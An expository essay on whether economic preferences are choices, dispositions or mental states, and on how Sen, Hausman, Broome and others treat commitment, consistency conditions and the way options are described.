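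To test that, we would have to change the choice of coffee and nothing else, perhaps by jogging the person's elbow so that her hand lands on the tea. She would presumably still choose the coffee gamble, since whatever made her favour coffee has not changed. The two choices are correlated because they share a cause, which most people would call her preference. A defender can say that a proper intervention would have to change that cause too. Beck replies that the position is then hard to distinguish from the view that preferences are internal states.

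### Thoma's defence

Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists need to refer to people's beliefs, but argues that they need to do so only to describe people's options. Thoma calls this a limited mentalism. As Beck reports her proposal, the description must be consistent with what the person believes about the options and include any feature the person perceives that would affect the choice.

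Under these rules, Tony chose Bella Napoli from among the places he thought were open. He thought Vesuvio was closed, so he did not choose Bella Napoli over it, and his choice is consistent with his going to Vesuvio next week. The economist now has to mention Tony's beliefs, but can still say that Tony's preferences are just his choices among the options as he saw them.

Hausman points out that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice. Both chose to eat at Bella Napoli, but only Vincent could have eaten at Vesuvio instead. Nobody could tell this by watching them. Hausman also thinks that economists who work out what people believe will be relying on mental preferences without admitting it, though he grants that Thoma can reply that economists don't need an account of how to attribute beliefs.

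Beck questions the condition about features that make a difference. He asks why the description should mention, say, that the restaurant is open but not the colour of its door. The obvious answer is that Tony cares whether it is open and doesn't care about the door. But then the economist is describing Tony's options using information about what motivates him, and has only given that information another name. Beck seems right about the evidence, because an observer would look for the same facts on either account. His objection is less damaging to Thoma's view of what "preference" means in a model, since she can grant that Tony has motives without calling them preferences.

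Thoma's positive argument is that economists gain from leaving psychology out. She observes that some choices come from habit and others from impulse, a sense of obligation or long deliberation, and that psychologists disagree about how these processes work. A theorist who identifies preferences with choices can treat all these choices alike, provided they are consistent, and can apply the same theory to rats and pigeons. Economics also stays clearly separate from psychology and does not depend on psychological theories that may turn out to be wrong.

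Hausman replies that an account in terms of total evaluations already leaves out most of this detail. He also doubts that identifying preferences with choices makes prediction easier. Someone's past votes between candidates P and Q help predict a vote between R and S only so far as they show which policies and personalities the voter favours. And the voter mainly cares about who wins, which no single voter chooses.

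### Coffee, tea and the detail a model needs

In her most original argument, Thoma answers her opponents' charge of bad psychology by making the same charge against them. In her example, she chooses coffee on an ordinary morning and tea before an important meeting, with both drinks in the house each time. Her flatmate, who knows her well, can easily explain the two choices by her taste for coffee and her wish to stay calm.

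He has more trouble fitting this into the economists' theory. If the options are just "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea", she seems to prefer each to the other. He can't treat her as indifferent, because he knows she would have made the same choices even if he had misplaced the drink she wanted and made it slightly harder to get. To find a consistent ranking, he has to describe the options in more detail, including the caffeine and the meeting. If the description is to fit other mornings too, it must also include how nice the coffee in the house is, whether the milk is running low, whether she is late, and whether she is trying to impress a tea drinker who is present.

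Thoma denies that she has attitudes to options as detailed as these. On the ordinary morning she is still tired, thinks of some delicious coffee, and makes it. She doesn't think about having no meeting, although a meeting would have stopped her. The two motives her flatmate cited explain her behaviour, but neither appears in the model as a preference, and the detailed preferences that do appear explain very little. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one picture card of a mythical creature for another and, when asked why, says "because I preferred it". We would think the child was making fun of us, because we wanted to know whether the new card was prettier, completed a set or gave some advantage in a game.

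A critic could say that the chooser must have weighed all these factors unconsciously, or she would not have chosen so consistently. Thoma is willing to call the process weighing, but she sees nothing to gain from supposing that it first produces a detailed preference, which then produces the choice, when it could produce the choice directly.

Hausman answers that Thoma's choices are no more detailed than her preferences, since she chose only coffee on one day and tea on the next. So anyone who includes the meeting and the milk in the options is idealising, whether they think of preferences as choices or as states of mind. But if Thoma makes coffee on a morning with no meeting, the lack of a meeting is a fact about her choice, whether or not she thinks of the choice that way. That she has an attitude to coffee-with-no-meeting is a further claim about her mind, and she has given reasons to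 doubt it.

Beck's reply is stronger. He asks why a preference must be a conscious attitude, or resemble an everyday desire, to count as mental. We could instead identify the preference with the whole mechanism that leads Thoma to coffee on ordinary mornings and to tea before meetings, even though only part of it is active on a given day and she is aware of even less of it.

He also thinks that ascribing such a mechanism adds information. Suppose the flatmate had observed her only on mornings without a meeting. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit all of those observations. It would summarise her behaviour well but misdescribe the mechanism that produces it, which also responds to meetings.

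This argument works against a theorist who counts only actual choices. Thoma also counts hypothetical choices, so she can agree that the function is wrong, because the chooser would drink tea before a meeting. She and Beck would then agree about everything the chooser would do, but disagree about whether the facts that explain those choices belong in an economist's account of what a preference is.

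### Mental states and dispositions

Beck's reply relies on functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. Beliefs represent the world to an agent, and preferences motivate the agent to act. Dietrich and List use a modest version of this idea to argue that preferences are real mental states. The best theories of economic decisions contain items that play the roles of preference and belief. In other sciences, researchers accept, at least provisionally, that the things their best theories require are real, unless they have independent reason to doubt the theory. Particle physicists, for example, had a theory that required the Higgs boson well before anyone detected one. If economics is a normal science, economists should treat preferences the same way.

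The two authors allow that a model may simplify a person's preferences, just as a model of a planet simplifies the planet. This answers the objection that nobody has preferences as complete as the theory requires, but not Thoma's objection that nothing in the head corresponds even roughly to the detailed preferences in the model.

Guala worries instead that the argument makes the conclusion too easy to reach. If playing the right role is enough, economists have been talking about mental states all along without knowing it, and it is hard to see why they argued about this for so long. He thinks they were arguing about how to do research. Behavioural economists wanted their colleagues to "look under the hood" and study how people decide. Functionalism in the philosophy of mind had the opposite appeal, because it seemed to let researchers understand the mind without first understanding the machinery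 of the brain.

In place of both views, Guala proposes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs. He writes the general form of a disposition like this, where C is the set of triggering circumstances and B is the behaviour:

C [+ causal basis] → B

Salt is soluble because it dissolves (B) when someone puts it in water (C). People knew this long before chemists could describe the causal basis, which is why the causal basis is in brackets. For preferences, C includes the agent's beliefs. Tony is disposed to go to Vesuvio when he believes it is open, so going elsewhere when he believes it is closed doesn't count against his preferring it. This account is enough to separate preferences from behaviour, and it leaves open what their causal basis is.

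The basis of a preference can vary a great deal. Guala's slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". Laboratory mice that have to work for different kinds of water follow a well-defined demand curve, and economists routinely ascribe preferences to households. In one of Guala's examples, Vince likes mountains and Margie likes the sea, so the family has a rule of spending half of each holiday in each place. For the family, the two are complements, like left and right shoes, although no member sees them that way. A group's beliefs can also depend on its rules, as when a hiring committee decides that it cannot consider some information about a candidate.

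On this account, psychology can still explain why human preferences take the form they do. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. Guala reads this as a psychological explanation of the shape of people's preferences, which are still dispositions. He admits that citing a disposition doesn't explain how the circumstances bring about the behaviour, as in Molière's joke about the doctors who explain that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

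Hausman had called preferences "belief-dependent dispositions" in his 2012 book, which helps explain why he could accept Guala's point and limit his own account to human preferences. He concedes that this limit makes his account less general than one that identifies preferences with choices. Guala doesn't deny that the disposition is psychological in ordinary human cases, so they still differ mostly over whether the concept of preference should include that fact.

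The right interpretation may also depend on what the theory is for. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that a mentalistic interpretation is better for describing how people decide, but that we need a behaviouristic one to say how they ought to decide. If utilities only represent a person's preferences, telling someone to maximise utility amounts to telling them to keep those preferences consistent.

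### What an observer has to find out

Neither Thoma nor her critics think that an observer can infer a preference from a choice alone, though they disagree about what preferences are. The observer also needs to know which options the person thought were available and what the person believed each option to be. Without this information, the observer will be wrong about Tony's favourite restaurant and Sam's taste for wasabi.

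When several people are involved, the observer also has to know what each expects the others to do. In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor Vince gives money to a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and would not give even if everyone else did. Tony believes that nobody else will give, and regrets that the fair will not take place. Beck argues that Tony's regret is good evidence that his preference depends on his expectations, and that an observer could use this evidence before either man changed his behaviour. Someone who thinks that preferences are only patterns of choice has no simple explanation of why a feeling should be evidence of a preference.

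We can know everything a person believes and still not know which features of the options motivated their choice. Dietrich and List discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium-sized apple when there is also a large one and a small one, but takes the small one when the large one is gone. The guest may be following a norm of politeness or may want the host's approval, and either motive would lead to the same choices at the table. To tell the motives apart, an observer could ask the guest or find out what the guest does when nobody is watching. Dietrich and List also mention psychological data and, occasionally, introspection. All of this evidence is fallible. A guest who wants approval has a reason to claim to be merely polite, so what the guest does in private is probably better evidence here than what the guest says.

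Even an observer who learns all of this may not be able to settle what Tony prefers. Suppose that on another evening he knows both restaurants are open and likes Vesuvio better, but goes to Bella Napoli because he promised his cousin, who works there. As with Bonnie's babysitting, Hausman and most people would disagree about which option Tony preferred, even if they agreed on everything he believed, felt and did.

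## Whether moral commitments belong inside preference

Tony kept a promise by eating at the restaurant he liked less. Economists debated how to describe choices like his long before Hausman wrote, and two early proposals gave each person more than one ranking.

### Arrow's values and Harsanyi's ethical preferences

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could combine its members' rankings of social states into a single ranking. A social state is a full description of what everyone consumes, how much everyone works and what the government provides. People can rank these states by their own consumption in each, and Arrow called this ranking their tastes. If they also consider their general standards of equity, they get a different ranking, which he called their values.

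Suppose a surgeon compares two tax plans. Plan 1 leaves her household with £90,000 a year. Plan 2 leaves it with £85,000 and pays for a clinic in a poor district that she never visits. She ranks Plan 1 first by her tastes but may rank Plan 2 first by her values. Arrow built his theory on values, though he thought markets respond only to tastes. He allowed that values need not be high-minded and might include a wish to keep up with richer people. He also doubted that the line between tastes and values was sharp, since someone who likes gardens enjoys a neighbour's well-kept lawn, and so has tastes that extend beyond their own consumption.

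The surgeon's values, in Arrow's sense, still include both her interest in the £5,000 and her concern for the clinic. Values in this sense are therefore close to Hausman's total evaluations, at least for choices between social states.

John Harsanyi divided preferences differently in a 1955 article on welfare and ethics. He defined subjective preferences as what a person actually prefers, for any reason, selfish or not, so an altruist's subjective preferences are altruistic. He defined ethical preferences as what the person would prefer on impersonal grounds alone. To find hers, the surgeon has to imagine that she has an equal chance of being anyone in the society. Suppose it has three members, whose utilities are 9, 4 and 2 under Plan 1 and 8, 5 and 5 under Plan 2. With an equal chance of being each member, her expected utility is 5 under Plan 1 and 6 under Plan 2, so her ethical preference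 is for Plan 2. She has this ethical preference even if she is the member whose utility would drop from 9 to 8, and even if she would vote against the plan.

Harsanyi was therefore separating impartial reasons from all others, including moral reasons that are partial. Many people think they have a moral duty to their home town, for example, but that duty isn't impersonal, so it can only affect their subjective preferences.

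### Sympathy and commitment

According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on Sen's work, Sen thought Harsanyi had made progress but objected that the two rankings, subjective and ethical, give a person no basis for choosing when they conflict. Harsanyi could answer that subjective preferences are what the person actually prefers, all reasons included, so they already settle the choice. On that reading, the ethical ranking affects what people do only if it changes their subjective preferences. Hausman later answered Sen in much the same way.

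Sen's main target was a narrower picture of human motives. *Rational Fools* (Sen 1977) begins with Edgeworth's principle that every agent is "actuated only by self-interest". Edgeworth did not think this was true of most people, but he thought it suited the study of war and contracts, and he defended it by arguing that people don't aim at the general happiness. Sen replies that people can also act on the claims of families, friends, local communities and social classes, which lie between those of oneself and those of everyone.

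He then separates two ways concern for others can affect what people do. If it makes you sick to know that others are being tortured, that is sympathy. If you feel no worse off but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Sen considers action based on sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because it can relieve the agent's own distress. Commitment is harder for economists to accommodate because it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", and much of their theory treats the two as the same. Peter and Schmid (2005) add narrow self-interest to sympathy and commitment as a third type of motivation in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, their introduction to a symposium on Sen's essay.

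Sen illustrates the difference with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. Boy A lets boy B choose, and B takes the large one. When A complains that this is unfair, B asks which one A would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," says A, and B points out that A has the smaller one. If A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because B's enjoyment would have pleased him, A has lost nothing. His anger suggests that he would have taken it because he thought he ought to, and would have been sorry to miss the large one.

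Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that sympathy need not lead to action. You can be glad that a friend has recovered from an illness without having done anything to help. Peacock calls this contemplative sympathy and contrasts it with active sympathy, where people benefit someone else and feel better as a result. People who act from active sympathy usually can't be sure the action will work, so their expected welfare gain is p × W, where W is the gain if it succeeds and p is the probability they give to success.

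Suppose a donor would gain 10 units of welfare from a stranger's recovery and thinks a gift has a 60% chance of bringing it about. Her expected gain is 6 units. If giving also lowers her welfare by 7 units and she gives anyway, she expects to end up 1 unit worse off. This is the simplest form of commitment, choosing an act despite expecting less welfare from it than from an available alternative.

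But commitment doesn't always involve a sacrifice. A nurse who reports a colleague for stealing drugs may expect a promotion for it. Sen extends the concept to such cases by asking what the nurse would have done if reporting the theft had ruined her chance of promotion. If she would still have reported it, she acted from commitment, although she also did what was best for herself. Peacock concludes that commitment differs from sympathy in the person's reason for the choice, not in how much welfare the person expects from it. This makes commitment hard to detect, because people can do the same act, with the same expected benefits, for either reason. Sen accepted this, and thought that economists would need evidence from introspection and discussion as well as from observed choices.

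### Rankings of rankings

Economists often expect one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices. Sen thought that someone who had no use for these distinctions must be a bit of a fool, and called this person the rational fool, "decked in the glory of his one all-purpose preference ordering". *Rational Fools* instead proposes a richer structure that includes metarankings, which are rankings of rankings.

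A diner can rank lamb, fish and a vegetarian dish in six ways, leaving out ties. She has one of these rankings when she thinks only about flavour, but she can also compare the six rankings themselves. If she says "I wish I liked vegetarian food more", she is rating a ranking with the vegetarian dish at the top more highly than the one she has.

A moral metaranking orders a person's possible rankings of actions by how moral they are. Sen lists several rankings a person might have over the same actions: one by personal welfare, one by personal welfare with sympathy left out, and one that guides actual choices. The most moral ranking could be one of these or a different one. A metaranking can also grade the rankings below the best one, so we can say a person has improved morally even if they haven't reached the best ranking. It doesn't have to be complete, so a person may be unsure how some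 rankings compare.

*Amartya Sen's commitments* argues that these second-order rankings can influence behaviour. Someone who prefers the lamb may order the vegetarian dish because she prefers an arrangement in which she chooses vegetarian food. This seems to describe some diners correctly, but many people who wish they liked vegetarian food order the lamb, and we can't predict from the metaranking alone who will do so. The commentary concedes that we don't yet have good theories of how principles, loyalties and self-interest combine into a decision.

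It isn't clear how far Sen wanted to take this structure as a theory of choice. Lehtinen notes that Sen never explicitly endorsed the models in which a person has several utility functions, and reads him as encouraging economists to notice the different things they mean by "preference".

### Hausman's case for one ranking

Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that revealed preference theory is wrong and that preferences are complex, incomplete and sensitive to context. But he thinks economists can better address Sen's concerns by using a single notion of preference and studying the many factors that determine preferences than by recognising several notions. On this view, sympathy and commitment are two of the factors that can lead someone to prefer one option to another.

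His main reason is that a single ranking keeps the theory of choice simple. If commitments are separate from preferences and can outweigh them, economists need to know what the commitments are and when they outweigh preferences, as well as what the person believes and prefers. An overall evaluation doesn't provide this information. When someone who would prefer to stay in keeps a promise to help a sister move, we learn that the promise outweighed that preference this time, but not whether it would have outweighed a fever or a ticket to a cup final.

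If a theorist found a consistent rule for when duty defeats preference, applying it to every pair of options would produce a ranking that determines what the person chooses, which is what Hausman means by a preference. The theorist could still use the word "preference" for only one of the considerations that go into this ranking, but would have to construct the total ranking as well.

Sen's example of an aeroplane window makes Hausman's view look less natural. A passenger in the window seat is enjoying the sunshine when his neighbour, who wants to see his screen to play a computer game, asks him to lower the shade. The passenger thinks the game is silly but lowers the shade out of courtesy. Sen treats the rule of courtesy as a constraint that the passenger imposes on himself, and thinks the passenger acts against his own preference.

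Lehtinen reports Hausman's reply that a constraint is a fact about what someone can choose, and the passenger could have left the shade up. If we treat courtesy as ruling out that option, lowering the shade is the best remaining option and so no longer goes against the passenger's preferences, and an onlooker who thinks it does has misidentified the options.

Lehtinen finds it implausible that the passenger preferred to lower the shade, and points out that the passenger isn't mistaken about his own options, whatever an onlooker thinks. Intuitions about the word "preference" matter here because Hausman and Sen agree about what moved the passenger and disagree only about which concept describes it.

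This objection weakens part of Hausman's case. According to Lehtinen, one of Hausman's four arguments for total preferences is that they roughly match the everyday use of the word "preference", and in the window example they don't. But the argument from simplicity doesn't depend on everyday usage.

### When both players give

The argument from simplicity is most persuasive for games. Suppose two strangers each have £10, and each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to keep it or give it away. If one of them gives, the other receives £20. Your own winnings are then:

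| | The other gives | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | £20 | £0 |
| You keep | £30 | £10 |

Whatever the other person does, you get £10 more by keeping your money. But if you both keep it, you each end up with £10, when you could each have had £20. If both players care only about their own winnings, this is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which individually rational choices leave everyone worse off. When people play games like this for money, many cooperate.

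In a passage that Lehtinen quotes, Hausman asks, "If preference and belief do not determine choice, what will?" He concludes that if the people who cooperate are rational, they aren't playing a prisoner's dilemma, because they care about something besides the money. Each may rank both giving above taking advantage of the other's gift. Hausman thinks economists should then find out how the players arrived at that ranking and write down the game they are actually playing.

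Sen says the players may instead rank the outcomes by their own winnings but follow a moral rule, and so act as if they ranked mutual giving first. If both do this, each gets £20 instead of £10, and so does better by the ranking they did not act on. Hausman can say that they won more money, but not that they satisfied their preferences better by not acting on them, because in his sense the only preferences they have are the ones they acted on.

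That seems a real loss if we want to understand why people support the rule, since a player may value it because it stops both players from acting on what they want. But for prediction, Sen's description is the one that needs supplementing, because we would have to know when players follow the rule and when they act on their own ranking. Commitments could be built into the solution concept to fill this gap, but Lehtinen thinks it would be very difficult to formalise what they imply in different games.

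### Anderson, Pettit and acting on someone else's goal

In later work, Sen divided the self-interested picture into three assumptions: a person's welfare depends only on their own consumption, their only goal is their own welfare, and each of their choices serves their own goals, whatever those are. Sympathy conflicts with the assumption about welfare, and commitment to a cause can conflict with the assumption about goals. Sen's most controversial claim is that commitment can also conflict with the assumption about choice.

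Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, credits Gary Becker and other economists with broadening the concept of self-interest, but objects that they still understand rationality as pursuing self-interest alone. People can also have good reason to follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. Living in a society gives them possible reasons to consider other people's goals too. The passenger at the window makes room for his neighbour's goal of playing the game, even though he doesn't want him to play it and might be pleased if the battery died.

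Philip Pettit objected to this claim in *Construing Sen on Commitment*, his contribution to the 2005 symposium. He accepted that commitments can change people's goals, as when someone who promises to water a neighbour's plants acquires the goal of keeping them alive. But he couldn't see how a commitment could lead people to act on no goal of their own. We ordinarily understand an action as something a person does to achieve a goal, given what they believe. If the passenger pulls down the shade on purpose, he must be trying to achieve something. Perhaps he is only trying to be courteous, or to let his neighbour see the screen, but that is now his goal, however he came to have it.

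Pettit's argument supports Hausman on a narrow point. If all intentional action serves the agent's goals, there is less reason to think that commitment works by a mechanism separate from preference. The argument doesn't show that people are selfish or that they always enjoy doing their duty. Sen can reply that calling every limit people place on their actions a "goal" stretches the word. A driver who stops at a red light on the way to the airport has the goal of catching a flight, but it seems odd to say that stopping at red lights is also one of her goals.

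Elizabeth Anderson (2001) defends Sen in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'* by asking whether people choose as individuals or as members of a group. She observes that economists use the single concept of preference to explain what people do, to define their welfare and to say what it is rational for them to choose. She argues that which principle a person should act on depends on how they identify themselves. The two strangers with £10 can each ask "What should I do?", and keeping the money then looks better. But if they regard themselves as members of a group, they can ask "What should *we* do?" The group gets £40 if both give, £30 if only one does and £20 if neither does, so giving is each person's part in the best joint plan.

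The players are now asking about combinations of actions that neither can choose alone, and neither has to become more generous or care more about the other's winnings. Hausman could still say that each now prefers to give. But that preference would be the conclusion of their reasoning, and if Anderson is right, economists can't explain how the players reached it by looking only at how each ranks the outcomes for themselves. It is still unclear what a player should do if she doubts that the other also thinks of them as "we", since she will get nothing if she gives and the other keeps.

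### A juror who hopes for an acquittal

Suppose a juror is deciding whether to convict a nineteen-year-old of robbery. The sentence is a mandatory ten years, which she thinks is cruel, and she hopes he will go free. The judge has told the jury to decide only whether the evidence proves the charge beyond reasonable doubt, and she believes it does. The verdict has to be unanimous and the other eleven jurors have voted to convict, so she could block the conviction, but she votes to convict too.

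In everyday terms, she preferred an acquittal but did her duty. In Hausman's terms, she preferred to vote for conviction. It may seem that his description loses her hope that the defendant would go free. It doesn't, because people also have preferences among outcomes they can't bring about. Her total ranking might be:

| Place | Her vote | What happens to the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convict | He goes free because the judge sets the verdict aside |
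| 2 | Convict | He goes to prison |
| 3 | Acquit | He goes free because prosecutors drop the case |
| 4 | Acquit | He goes to prison after a retrial |

She wants an acquittal in the sense that, whichever way she votes, she ranks his freedom above his imprisonment. But she ranks both outcomes in which she votes according to the evidence above both in which she doesn't. Hausman calls preferences among the actions open to a person *final preferences*. Her final preference is to vote to convict, which is consistent with hoping that something will save the defendant.

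The total ranking can also represent trade-offs. If the penalty were death, the juror might refuse to convict whatever the evidence. If we describe the options by penalty as well as by vote, her ranking shows where she would change her mind. We can then predict that she would convict if the sentence were two years, and compare her with another juror who would refuse once it reached five. Saying only that "duty outweighed her preference" describes one verdict and gives no basis for predicting the next. To predict it, we would also have to specify how she weighs duty against sympathy, which means constructing a total ranking.

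But two jurors with this ranking may have reached it in different ways. One may have weighed her sympathy against the evidence and found the evidence stronger. The other may have refused to weigh her sympathy at all, because the judge's question was only about the evidence. A ranking could represent the second juror by putting the evidence ahead of any amount of sympathy, but it would be the same for a juror whose sympathy happened never to be strong enough. If we treat duty as separate from preference, we can say that the first juror's duty outweighed her sympathy, while the second's excluded it from consideration.

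Two jurors who rank the four outcomes the same way may also disagree about which ranking it would be best to have, a difference that Sen's metarankings capture. One juror may be proud that she followed the evidence. The other may have followed it because she was used to obeying judges, and may wish she were the kind of person who could have held out for an acquittal. Hausman can record that wish as a further fact about the second juror, but it doesn't appear in the table.

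Pettit would say that the juror who followed the evidence had the goal of reaching a correct verdict. Suppose she learned that if she voted dishonestly, two jurors in the next courtroom would vote honestly. If her goal were for juries to reach correct verdicts, she would have some reason to vote dishonestly. But she might refuse even to consider it, because the rule she follows applies to her own vote. Pettit could reply that her goal is only that she herself should vote on the evidence today. That fits her behaviour, but it only restates her rule as a goal, and we learn nothing more about her from it.

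The choice of words also affects what people might infer from her vote. If we say she "preferred conviction", someone could easily conclude that she wanted the defendant in prison. Saying she "preferred acquittal" could suggest that she would have blocked the verdict if she could, but she had that power and didn't use it.

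## When a preference concept fits every possible choice

If the juror had voted to acquit, Hausman could have said that she preferred to acquit. He would have had to change the table showing her ranking, but not the claim that she voted as she preferred. A concept of preference that includes duty, sympathy, courtesy and whim seems to fit anything a person does, so one might call it empty.

People who call such a concept empty could be making any of three criticisms. They might mean that no choice could conflict with a theory that uses the concept. They might mean that the concept explains nothing, because "she chose it because she preferred it" only repeats that she chose it. Or they might mean that it doesn't distinguish tastes from norms. If we hear that a guest preferred the pear, we don't learn whether he likes pears or was being polite. An answer to one criticism need not answer the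 others, since a theory could predict all of a guest's choices without showing which he made from taste and which from politeness.

### The last apple

Sen devised an example in which choices seem at first to conflict with the theory. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, set it at a party, where a guest is offered a tray with one apple and several pears. He would like the apple but thinks it rude to take the only fruit of its kind, so he takes a pear. Suppose that if the tray had held a second apple, he would have taken the apple he turned down.

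These choices breach a condition called contraction consistency, also known as Chernoff's condition or property α. It requires that if you would choose an option from a large menu, you would still choose it from a smaller menu that includes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formal version, where C(A) is the set of options that a person might choose from menu A:

If B is part of A, and x is in both B and C(A), then x is in C(B).

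Call the apples a₁ and a₂ and the pears p. The guest chooses as follows:

- C({a₁, a₂, p}) = {a₁}
- C({a₁, p}) = {p}

He takes a₁ from the larger tray, so he should also take it from the smaller one. The only difference between the trays is a₂, which he was going to leave anyway. He also violates Hausman's condition of context independence, since his preference between a₁ and a pear depends on what else is on the tray.

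Few people would call the guest irrational once they knew his reason. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused. In his view, we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

Economists can remove the breach by describing the options more fully, as Thoma's flatmate did with her coffee and tea. The guest's ranking is then:

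| Place | Option |
|---|---|
| 1 | An apple, leaving another apple |
| 2 | A pear, leaving other pears |
| 3 | The only apple |

He takes a pear from the smaller tray, which offers his second- and third-ranked options, and an apple from the larger tray, which offers his first and second. Both times he takes the option he ranks higher, and the three options form a single consistent ranking.

### A utility function for any behaviour

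The trouble is that the same method can make any behaviour look consistent. Suppose another guest picks fruit by rolling a die, with these results:

| Tray | What he takes |
|---|---|
| Apple, pear, plum | Apple |
| Apple, pear | Pear |
| Apple, plum | Plum |

He takes the apple from the full tray but rejects it on both smaller ones, and he has no reason for this. We can still find a utility function that he maximises. Let A be any menu, and assume that he always takes at least one option from it. Replace each option x with the pair (x, A), meaning "x taken from menu A", and assign utilities as follows:

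u(x, A) = 1 if he takes x from A, and 0 if he does not.

When he faces menu A, every available pair has the label A. At least one pair has a utility of 1, and the pairs with a utility of 1 are exactly the options he takes, so he always takes an option with the highest available utility. This argument works for any pattern of choices. The ranking is also complete and transitive, because it is a ranking by numbers. If he faced the same menu twice and chose differently, we could add the date to the label.

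Contraction consistency now holds trivially. The condition compares choices from a menu with choices from part of it, but options from different menus have different labels, so no menu is part of another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that violating the condition becomes "a logical impossibility". The utility function also can't predict what the guest will choose from a new tray, since we don't know which option to assign the 1 until the guest has chosen.

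To avoid this result, they propose that theorists distinguish two ways of taking the same fruit only when the difference is relevant to the agent's concerns. For the polite guest, taking an apple from a tray with two apples is the same option as taking one from a tray with three, because neither would be the only apple. He could therefore still breach the condition by taking an apple when there were two but a pear when there were three, since his rule against taking the only fruit of its kind would not explain the change. The proposal lies between the standard theory, which never distinguishes options by their menus, and a theory that always does, which any choices would fit.

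Describing options more fully can produce new predictions as well as protect the theory. In an example from the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner offered steak or fish orders fish. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available, and the diner switches to steak. The diner thinks that only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails, and trusts only a good restaurant to cook steak. The relevant option is therefore "steak that is probably good", which we can describe without mentioning the menu. If this description is right, hearing from a friend that the kitchen was excellent should have the same effect as hearing about the snails.

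One alternative in the polite guest's case is to leave the options as they are and shorten the menu. Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss a model by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura in which social norms remove some options before the agent chooses. The polite guest then never has the only apple as an option, and he chooses consistently from what remains. But the model assumes that people never break the norm. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the only mango on the tray, though the same person would leave the only pear. To describe this person, we need a ranking that weighs politeness against the desire for a mango, as a total evaluation does.

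Sen's point still holds, because economists need to know what the guest thinks is rude before they can describe his options. If his choices still look inconsistent, Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain, then either the description leaves out something he cares about, or he doesn't choose consistently among the options described in that way, or both. His choices don't show which is true, and the economist may always have missed one of his concerns. But the economist could get independent evidence about those concerns, for example by asking him about manners before the tray arrives. What he did next could then count against the theory.

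### Maurice's holidays

John Broome proposed a stricter limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs his argument, which concerns a man called Maurice. When he has only two options, Maurice chooses staying at home over going to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences seem to form a loop.

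Maurice replies that there are two ways of staying at home. If he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, he would look like a coward, but he wouldn't if he turned down Rome. From best to worst, his ranking is:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

The loop is gone, but if Maurice may divide options whenever he likes, transitivity rules out nothing. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. His solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's preferences are therefore transitive only if it is rational to care about looking like a coward. Otherwise, his two ways of staying at home count as one, and his preferences form a loop.

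Broome also considers letting people divide options as finely as they like, but requiring them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them justifies a preference. Maurice could then treat the two ways of staying at home as separate options, but if cowardice were not a rational concern, he would have to be indifferent between them. He would still be irrational, because he ranks one above Rome and the other below mountaineering.

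Either rule blocks the utility function for the guest with the die. A plum on the tray gives him no reason to treat the apple differently, so we can't use the plum to make his choices consistent. The polite guest can keep his distinction as long as it is rational to care about being rude.

With either rule, we have to decide what it is rational to care about before we can say whether someone's preferences are transitive. This is a normative question, and we cannot answer it from the person's choices or the axioms. Broome used this result against a view associated with David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he explains that a Humean thinks no single preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's little finger. A *moderate* Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as those that violate transitivity.

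Broome argues that the moderate Humean's position is unstable. Without a limit on how people divide options, transitivity doesn't constrain their preferences among the options they actually face. With either of his limits, some preferences are irrational on their own, such as a preference between two ways of staying at home that differ in nothing worth caring about. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Broome writes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". An economist who uses the axioms as a standard of rationality but takes no view on what people should want is in much the same position.

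Broome's rule also fits awkwardly with the idea of a total evaluation, which includes whatever the *agent* takes to matter. Suppose a guest never takes the fourth apple from the left because he thinks the number four is unlucky. Once we know this, his choices are easy to predict. But if his superstition can't justify a preference, Broome's rule prevents us from treating the fourth apple as a different option, and his choices look inconsistent. He may indeed be irrational, but an economist trying to predict which apple he will take would do better to treat the fourth apple as a different option, as he does.

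### Letting the agent decide what matters

A less judgemental rule divides the options wherever the agent sees a relevant difference, whether or not anyone else thinks it is worth caring about. The superstitious guest could then treat the fourth apple as a separate option, but the guest with the die could not use the plum to explain his choices unless he cared about it.

According to Mamou, James Dreier defends a rule of this kind. Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about what he turns down in order to stay at home. If Maurice hadn't noticed the loop, or had noticed it and didn't care, Dreier would call his preferences irrational. As evidence that Maurice does care, Dreier looks at whether he would rather stay at home having turned down Rome than go mountaineering. Maurice can only imagine this choice; nobody could offer it to him, because offering him mountaineering would also change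 what staying at home meant.

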